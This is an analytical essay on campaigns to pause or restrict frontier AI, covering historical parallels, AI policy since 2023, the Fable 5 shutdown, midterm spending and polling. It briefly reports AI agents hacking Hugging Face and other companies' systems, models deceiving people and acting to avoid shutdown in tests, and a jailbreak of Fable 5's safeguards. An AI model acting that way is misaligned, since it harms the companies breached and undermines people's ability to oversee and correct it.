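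Support for the landmine treaty has also depended on how secure its members feel. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they might need mines and withdrew. Finland left in January 2026, eight months before it helped lead the declaration on keeping AI under human control. Landmines are cheap weapons that many generals considered dispensable. Military planners expect much more from AI, so an AI treaty that let members leave on a few months' notice would probably not survive a serious crisis.

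### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign's demand was the most like a pause on AI. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check that the other had complied. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

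The resolution was not binding. Three weeks later the same House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile, and in October the Senate rejected the freeze. Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in the 1984 election against a candidate who supported it. Most Americans told pollsters they wanted a freeze, but evidently few of them chose a president on that basis.

Reagan did change course, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles, with inspectors at each other's sites. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed. The protests may have made Reagan keener to be seen as a peacemaker, but the treaty is hard to imagine without Gorbachev, who did not answer to American voters. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

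The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest parallel to AI, because it involved two rival powers, a military race and a need for verification. It is also the least encouraging case for campaigners. They built a far larger movement than PauseAI has and won votes across the country, but still didn't get the freeze. The financial obstacle is even greater for AI, because arms manufacturers could expect governments to keep buying other weapons during a freeze, while a pause would threaten the main business of several of the world's most valuable companies.

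### Speed and the number of developers

The two fastest campaigns took about three years to get a government or legislature to act, and the GM campaigners had already spent a decade preparing. If the AI incidents of summer 2026 were the equivalent of Dolly and mad cow disease, a similar schedule would bring serious restrictions in about 2029. That would be in time if AI progresses as slowly as Narayanan expects, but much too late if AI takes over within a year, which Christiano considers possible.

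An AI campaign could take less time because there are so few frontier developers. Landmine campaigners had to deal with dozens of producing countries, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover nearly all frontier AI. The drawback is that campaigners have few alternatives if a government refuses. Anti-GM activists who failed in one capital could try another, and Canada could pursue a landmine treaty without the great powers. The nuclear freeze campaign had no such alternative when it failed to persuade Reagan.

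Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty 25 months after they first met in November 1985. None of the four campaigns got a binding result that soon after its launch. Two leaders who want an agreement can reach one quickly, and because AI's timelines are shorter, that may be the only kind of agreement that can be reached in time.

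## What has moved AI policy since 2023

Since 2023 governments have set up institutes to test AI, passed state laws on AI safety and once forced a leading model offline, but none has ordered a pause. Campaigners, AI incidents, company insiders and rival firms may each have contributed to these changes. How much any of them mattered depends partly on whether the government would have done much the same thing at much the same time without them.

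### The 2023 letter and the summits

No laboratory is known to have stopped training because of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, and no government imposed the moratorium it asked for. In April of that year, Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter. Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced a new AI company in July.

Governments did start paying attention. A month after the letter, Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A few days later they signed the one-sentence extinction statement, and he responded publicly. In June he announced the first AI safety summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Britain and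 the United States announced testing institutes.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT already had over 100 million users, so governments would have had to do something about AI anyway. Sunak also wanted a prominent role for Britain. The letter and the statement probably had the most influence on the summit's agenda, since a meeting about jobs and copyright would have been a more obvious response to a popular chatbot. Company heads had an advantage over the campaigners because they attended the summit and could support testing, which was a small burden for them.

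American policy had equally mixed origins. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's worries. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The AI summits also moved away from safety. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts were more interested in investment, and Britain and the United States soon took the word "safety" out of their AI institutes' names. In September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quoted safety policies in which Meta had said it would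 "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their safeguards fell short. Sanders presented his bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of campaigners getting a bill written and passed. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of three groups that sponsored it, and State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

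OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed California's SB 1047, as did several of the state's Democratic members of Congress. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 employees of AI companies publicly supported it. Both houses passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

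The campaigners had to win majorities in both chambers, but the industry could stop the bill by persuading Newsom alone. Support from insiders evidently wasn't enough to prevent his veto, and nobody outside his office knows whether he vetoed the bill because of lobbying or for the reason he gave.

The bill still had an effect. Newsom appointed experts to advise him on what to do instead, and a year later he signed a weaker law by Wiener, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to soften the RAISE Act's reporting rules and reduce its penalties before she signed it, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The industry's main political group supported the final law. In both states, campaigners can fairly claim that a law would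 not have passed so soon without them, but the companies had a large say in what it required.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tied the ban to broadband funding to get it through the Senate. The effort failed when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise because she thought it would not protect children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

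The 99 votes to remove the ban make opposition look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost. The fight had been close until the final hours, so the people who persuaded Blackburn to oppose the ban, or made it politically safer for her to do so, mattered more than the lopsided vote suggests. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected, along with child-safety groups and the populist right. AI safety groups helped, but most of the coalition was defending children, artists or the rights of states.

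Voters were on the coalition's side. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. In December 2025, Trump nevertheless gave the industry much of what it had lost in Congress by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate vote still mattered because an executive order can't repeal a state's law, but the coalition had stopped the industry only in Congress.

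### How the government took Fable 5 offline

The strongest action any government has taken against a frontier model did not result from a visible campaign. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model and restricted it to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstruct what happened next.

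| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, then tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source |
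| 12 June, after 5 p.m. | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbids Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without government approval |
| 12 June, 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone |
| Late June | The government lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is back worldwide, after nineteen days |

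Lutnick's order used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods abroad. American rules also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it cut off every user.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. According to Fortune (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's source said the government called with a deadline but gave no details of the threat.

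They also disagree about the danger. Anthropic said that other models on the market could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. But Britain's AI Security Institute had built its own jailbreak within hours of getting access, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so safeguards that people could easily bypass were a legitimate worry.

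### Who had leverage over Fable 5

Jassy's call is the obvious cause. His company, Amazon, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but also develops competing models. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

The administration was already close to acting, though. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had also given Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond those officials had approved, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. And the company was suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, although Sacks denied any connection. Given this, another jailbreak report might well have set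 off the same order a few weeks later, so Jassy probably affected when the order came more than whether it came.

He also couldn't control what officials did with his information. He told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. It isn't clear that he expected any restriction.

*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a less direct cause: Anthropic had been the leading lobbyist for taking AI's dangers seriously, and "the government was listening". If so, years of warnings from safety researchers and campaigners may also have contributed, because they shaped how Anthropic talked about its own models. This is plausible but nearly impossible to test. Officials justified the order by citing the risk of cyberattacks and did not mention extinction or loss of control.

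A campaigner who wanted to copy Jassy would need a demonstration that officials could understand in one phone call, a cabinet member who would take the call, and a legal power that the government could use without a vote. Independent testers can produce such a demonstration, but few cabinet members would take the call. ControlAI's American briefings have been for Congress and its staff, who could not have issued Lutnick's order.

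The Fable 5 case is also a poor precedent for a pause. Lutnick's order took a product away from customers but did not forbid anyone to train a better one. Albergotti thought that applying the same rule to every company would make frontier models unprofitable to develop and perhaps illegal, because so many of the researchers are foreign, but the government never applied it that widely.

Fournes replied to this case that whatever one executive does overnight, another can undo. That was if anything too cautious, since the same administration undid the order in under three weeks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) makes Fournes's point about executive measures in general and calls on Congress to legislate. The order might not have survived a lawsuit either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was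 on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress never designed the powers behind it for AI that people use over the internet.

Some of the effect outlasted the order. To get its models back, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, it also said it would let federal agencies test new models before release. Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had asked all AI companies to allow such testing voluntarily. After the shutdown, they had seen what could happen to a company that annoyed the White House. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

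Campaigners who want licensing might welcome that, but nobody outside the negotiations knows the standard a model has to meet. The Atlantic Council's proposal would make the government publish its criteria, justify any emergency order in writing and send the evidence to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Such a law would make a sudden shutdown harder to impose but also harder to challenge in court, which is probably good on balance for people who want restrictions to last.

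### The attention of September 2026

OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their AI had got into other companies' systems. But public attention didn't peak until September, after Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and Amodei had called for a slower pace.

This delay suggests that the incident alone would not have caused the surge. Hacking stories are common, and most people had never heard of Hugging Face. Coxon and Amodei gave the public a reason to treat this one as a sign of something worse, and people listened because both knew the technology from the inside. A resignation or an essay without a recent incident would probably have received less coverage, as earlier ones had. Campaigners did little to start the surge, but they were ready to use it. PauseAI UK had somewhere for worried people to sign up, and ControlAI had a bill ready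 for Alex Sobel to introduce in Parliament.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

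Besides the ban, the pause and the penalties, the bill would make companies submit their plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system. The department would monitor frontier AI throughout its life and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

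The bill's most far-reaching provision may be its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Current models have deceived people in tests, so this ban, like the bill's definition of superintelligence, could cover products already on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

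The ban's supporters are mainly progressives, who see it as a priority for Congress and for the next Democratic presidential candidates (Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Some people who fear superintelligence withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

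The midterm elections improved the bill's chances, but only slightly. It expires with the old Congress in January 2027, so its sponsors must reintroduce it. On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, projected that the Democrats would win as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A ban would need his signature or many Republican votes, and many of the new Democrats are moderates. Weaker rules on testing or licensing have a much better chance.

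Sanders's office gives the July incident as a reason for the bill, but he had already been calling for a pause on advanced AI, so the incident can't explain his whole position. In September he added a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had been requesting for at least a year. His bill and ControlAI's British bill both use the word "precursors", which suggests that campaigners influenced the American text, directly or through other people's proposals. If so, the incident influenced the timing of a bill that campaigners had helped to shape.

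### What election money bought

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the November 2026 midterms, mainly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants | Light regulation under one national law | Stronger safeguards; more room for state laws |
| Main known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic, which gave $20 million for public education only |
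| Money it said it had raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Candidates supported in primaries, to the end of June | 25 won, 1 lost, 2 still waiting | All won except one |

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million of spending by AI groups, of which $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more safety or are hostile to big technology companies. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million. The industry's critics are usually outspent in lobbying, but on either count they were not outspent in this election.

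The largest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. That is 25 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry defeated Bores but did not get a representative who disagreed with him about AI. Earlier in the race, each side had shown reporters a poll suggesting that its own advertisements were working.

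The impressive records in the table mean little, because a group can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose spokesman boasted of winning 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future followed the same strategy in the early primaries, while Public First chose closer races (Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*). *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side with cryptocurrency or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive general-election races called by 4 November.

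The AI industry's biggest election loss was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The spending may have helped Andrews by giving her something to attack. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. But most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. If voters had punished candidates for siding with the AI industry, Public First's Republicans should have done better than the others. A Democratic landslide explains both sets of defeats more simply. Gage also reports that two groups hostile to big technology companies targeted eleven candidates and all eleven lost, but the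 landslide makes this weaker evidence of the groups' influence, depending on how many of the eleven would have lost anyway.

Election money can influence policy without changing who wins, because legislators may vote differently if they fear a rich group will spend against them. After Fairshake's network spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, Congress passed a law that the cryptocurrency industry wanted. White thinks Fairshake's losses in 2026 have made it much less frightening. Leading the Future has the same problem and has just over $20 million left.

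### Data centres and the vote

On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Disruption on that scale would slow the industry's expansion more than any policy that campaigners against superintelligence have won.

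Those campaigners can't take much credit. The local fights are mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, and ControlAI refuses to support moratoriums. Local opponents had an advantage over anyone seeking a treaty because residents could vote directly on a building near their homes, without first persuading a legislator. The effect on frontier AI is uncertain, since companies can build elsewhere and will probably give scarce capacity to their most valuable training runs first.

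Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered in the other races. Hashim thinks it decided votes only in some local contests and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) adds that AI probably touched on issues that decided votes, such as the economy and corruption. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

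In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, a high share for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections. But voters can call AI a major factor and still vote for the party they have always supported. Hashim's view fits the results better, because the Democrats did well almost everywhere, whether or not AI was an issue in the race.

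### Better ways to assign credit

Campaigners usually claim influence by pointing out that they asked for something and then got it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) is more systematic. It examines 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. In one, British students got the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. The study found that success was often partial or reversible, and that it depended on several conditions at once, including harm that people could trace to a particular system, a visible coalition, and an acceptable alternative for the institution under pressure. The students had all three, but campaigners for a pause cannot yet point to identifiable victims, and AI companies see no acceptable alternative to building better models.

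The study includes only cases where somebody made a demand, so it can't show how often institutions change course without one. One researcher built a timeline for each of the 43 cases, and a colleague checked it. They disagreed about 12 cases, mainly because the colleague had found evidence that the first researcher had missed. Campaigns' own histories of their victories usually get no such check, so they are likely to be wrong at least as often.

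The best evidence about what caused a single event is something that would exist only if one explanation were true. If the Commerce Department drafted its Fable 5 order before 11 June, Jassy's call only set the date. If the first draft came after the call, he deserves much more of the credit. A congressional committee could find out by asking for the documents. Early drafts of the Sanders–Casar bill would show when the language about precursors appeared and who had been in touch with the drafters.

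Some campaign work is repeated often enough to test with an experiment. ControlAI can't brief all 535 members of Congress at once, so it could draw lots to decide which half to approach first. Suppose 15% of the first group (about 40 members) later co-sponsored a bill, compared with 5% of the others (about 13). Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. But it could easily produce a gap between 8% and 5%, so the experiment would miss a small effect. It would also understate the effect if briefed members persuaded colleagues who hadn't been briefed. The super PACs could also test their advertisements by choosing at random where to run them.

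Treaties and presidential orders are too rare for that. Before each decision, a campaign can instead publish a forecast of the chance of success with and without its planned work. One such forecast proves little, but after twenty or thirty a donor could see whether the campaign tends to overestimate its influence. It would also help for the donor to pay someone independent to interview the officials involved, including those who turned the campaign down. Officials may be too polite to tell campaigners that they made no difference, but they have less reason to hold back with an outsider.

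## What would persuade voters and legislators

Most Americans already say that AI is moving too fast. The difficulty for campaigners is that very few of these people base their vote on the issue, write to anyone about it or march over it, and most legislators feel little pressure to act.

### How many people want AI slowed

In February 2026, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in which 64% said AI was advancing too quickly. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the poll.

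Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of the biggest AI companies called for a slower pace. The polls aren't perfectly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure" and almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was. Excluding the unsure respondents would raise Pew's figure to 75%. With or without them, there is no evidence in the two polls that the summer's events persuaded more people.

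Polls also differ on which age group is most worried. In a YouGov (2026) survey from 29 May to 1 June, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, according to the AP's report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Young people's opinions of AI may have worsened during the year. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

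Support for a slowdown depends heavily on the alternative the pollster offers. The table compares questions from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025); Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute; Fox News's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025); Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall); and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

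| Poll | Date and sample | What the pollster asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight | July–August 2025; 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% for, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025; 2,000 adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds for |
| Bryson Gillette | The same | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three quarters for |
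| Balara | December 2025; registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
| Vigers and Lall | Adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security at the cost of speed, or top speed at the cost of those rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Rutgers | August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

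Caution leads by 71 points when the alternative is weaker data security, but by only 34 when it is innovation. A politician who wants the country to race ahead on AI can also cite the Gallup survey, in which 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

The Bryson Gillette poll suggests that people hold these preferences loosely. More than a third of respondents must have supported both an immediate pause and slow, regulated development, though companies can't do both at once. Regulating AI like software was also more popular than a pause. When the pollsters asked about "superhuman AI", 64% said that nobody should build it ever, or until someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Only 30% said never. The conditional prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement is therefore much closer to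 public opinion than Stop AI's permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

None of the pause questions mentioned a drawback. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. A pause would have drawbacks too, such as later medical discoveries and lower share prices. If $5 a month can reduce support for a data centre by 14 points, the AI industry could probably reduce the 67% considerably by telling voters about the drawbacks of a pause.

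### Few voters put AI first

Salience is how much an issue affects the way people vote or act, as distinct from what they tell a pollster. A demanding test of it is to ask an open question and see whether people mention the issue. For Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), interviewers asked 1,001 adults to name the most important problem facing the United States. The government and poor leadership came first with 26%, followed by the cost of living with 14%, the economy in general with 13%, and immigration with 9%. Jobs got 3%. Fewer than 0.5% named advances in computers or technology, a category that had not risen above 1% in any month since December.

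Some people who fear that AI will take their job may have answered "jobs" or "the economy" in Gallup's poll. The poll also came before the Hugging Face breach, so AI would probably do better now. AI did far better in NBC's November exit poll, but NBC's question named AI, while Gallup's left people to bring it up themselves. Legislators mostly learn what voters care about from letters and public meetings, where people also choose what to raise, so Gallup's question is a better guide to the pressure legislators feel.

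The gap between opinion and action is very large. In the United States, 64% of adults is about 170 million people, while only about 30,000 people in Britain and the United States combined had written to politicians through ControlAI when it last gave a joint count. PauseAI's rally in Berlin in September 2026 was one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung.

Part of the reason people stay at home is that, as with any cause, they would benefit from a pause whether or not they campaigned for it. Fatalism also discourages them. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 67% expected companies to build superhuman AI and only 23% expected anything to prevent it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Nearly two thirds of people think the government has done too little to regulate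 AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026)), but almost as many lack faith in its ability to regulate AI properly (Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*).

Da Rui and Fournes think this fatalism is self-fulfilling, because if enough people believe that nobody can stop the race, nobody tries. If they are right, campaigners may achieve more by pointing to a small victory than by publicizing another frightening fact about AI, because supporters who already expect disaster need a reason to think that a letter could help.

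The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers, and half say they are worried. Political psychologists generally find that anger gets people to take part in politics more than worry does, so campaigners may find it more useful to track anger than the share who think AI is moving too fast.

### Arguments and messengers

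Asking people to rate arguments gives campaigners little guidance, because people who dislike the idea of advanced AI seem to agree with almost any objection to it. Bryson Gillette's respondents read a description of superhuman AI and then judged six reasons not to build it. Extinction and loss of control each got 66%, the concentration of power got 65%, and the weakest argument got 61%. When the question was about AI that only matches skilled professionals, mass unemployment got 61%, again close to the other arguments.

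The most popular argument in the survey was that expert-level AI could cure diseases, which 83% of respondents considered a good reason to develop it. Campaigners can reply that most of them would still allow existing AI to be used for medical research, but this takes longer to explain than "AI will cure cancer".

The risk of extinction was a much more persuasive argument among people who knew more about AI. Of those who scored high on a test of what AI can do, 79% considered it a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. For mass unemployment, the figures were 67% and 53%. But many high scorers may have already heard the extinction argument by following the safety debate, since the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Explaining the technology may therefore not be enough to persuade others.

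Experiments are more informative, because researchers decide who sees which message. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested critics' long-standing complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

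This is good news for groups that talk about extinction and want to work with groups such as Pull The Plug, but it answers the complaint only for individual readers. Parliamentary committees can't divide their attention between two issues as easily as individuals can. The experiments also measured opinions, so they can't show whether a frightening headline leads anyone to write to a politician a month later.

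Bryson Gillette's respondents were most willing to trust university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists on AI safety, though one in five trusted nobody. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves.

The people who did most to get AI into the news in September 2026 were a company's chief executive and a researcher who had just left the same company. Both were speaking, or appeared to be speaking, against their own financial interest, which can make even a distrusted source convincing. A campaign group lacks this advantage because warning about AI is its job. It would often do better to stay in the background and find a professor or a former employee to give the warning.

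### The $8 million advertising campaign

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. Combs, in *Protect what's human*, puts its cost at $8 million. One advertisement asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines can't raise children. Another praises the hands that built America and ends with a call to regulate AI. The campaign's supporters include Megan Garcia, who sued Google and Character.ai after her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot.

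National polls can't show whether the $8 million campaign worked. Pew's February survey began about a week after Combs's report, and the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in September. But $8 million is about three cents per American adult, so even a successful campaign might not show up in a national average.

Other research on political advertising suggests that any effect would be short-lived. During the 2006 election for governor of Texas, Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues decide at random where and when about $2 million of its advertisements would run. The television advertisements had a strong effect on support for Perry, but it faded within a week or two. A candidate can allow for this by advertising just before polling day, but a campaign for AI regulation has no such date until a bill comes up for a vote. The institute might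 have got more from its money by saving it until then.

The two advertisements also don't mention superintelligence or the ban that the institute demands. They might have persuaded people to support regulating AI, but most Americans already did. The best defence of the advertisements is that they were meant to make people care more, which a mother who has lost her son can do better than an argument about superintelligence can. The institute would still have to turn concern about chatbots and children into support for a ban.

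### Why legislators don't act

Legislators may do nothing about superintelligence because they don't know about the danger, don't believe in it, or see no reward for acting. Each obstacle needs a different remedy, so campaigners waste money if they address the wrong one.

Ignorance is the easiest obstacle to overcome. A single briefing was enough to get nearly half of the unpersuaded British politicians who met ControlAI to sign its statement.

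Disbelief is harder to overcome, because a sceptical legislator has heard the argument and thinks it is wrong or premature. Repeating it won't help much, especially if it comes from a lobbyist, since Camp and colleagues found that legislators had reason to distrust lobbyists. A demonstration may work better. British ministers took the summer's incidents seriously because agents had done what researchers had warned they might do. Legislators who think superintelligence is decades away would also need evidence about the pace of progress, such as METR's measurements of how much AI accelerates research.

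If legislators believe AI is dangerous but see no reward for acting, more evidence about AI won't move them, but evidence about their own voters might. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a proposed tax rebate, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's lower house the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Congressional offices may also lack this information. When Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff, many misjudged what their constituents thought about issues such as gun control and carbon emissions. Staff who relied more on business groups for information were less accurate.

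AI campaigners could copy the New Mexico experiment for the price of some local polls. Da Rui and Fournes think that people keep quiet about their concern over AI because they wrongly assume it is unpopular, and that each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. A poll showing a legislator that 60% of the district wants AI slowed could start the same process in a parliament. But it wouldn't show that any of those voters would switch parties over AI. To believe that, the legislator would need to see letters, a crowded public meeting or a colleague losing a seat over the issue.

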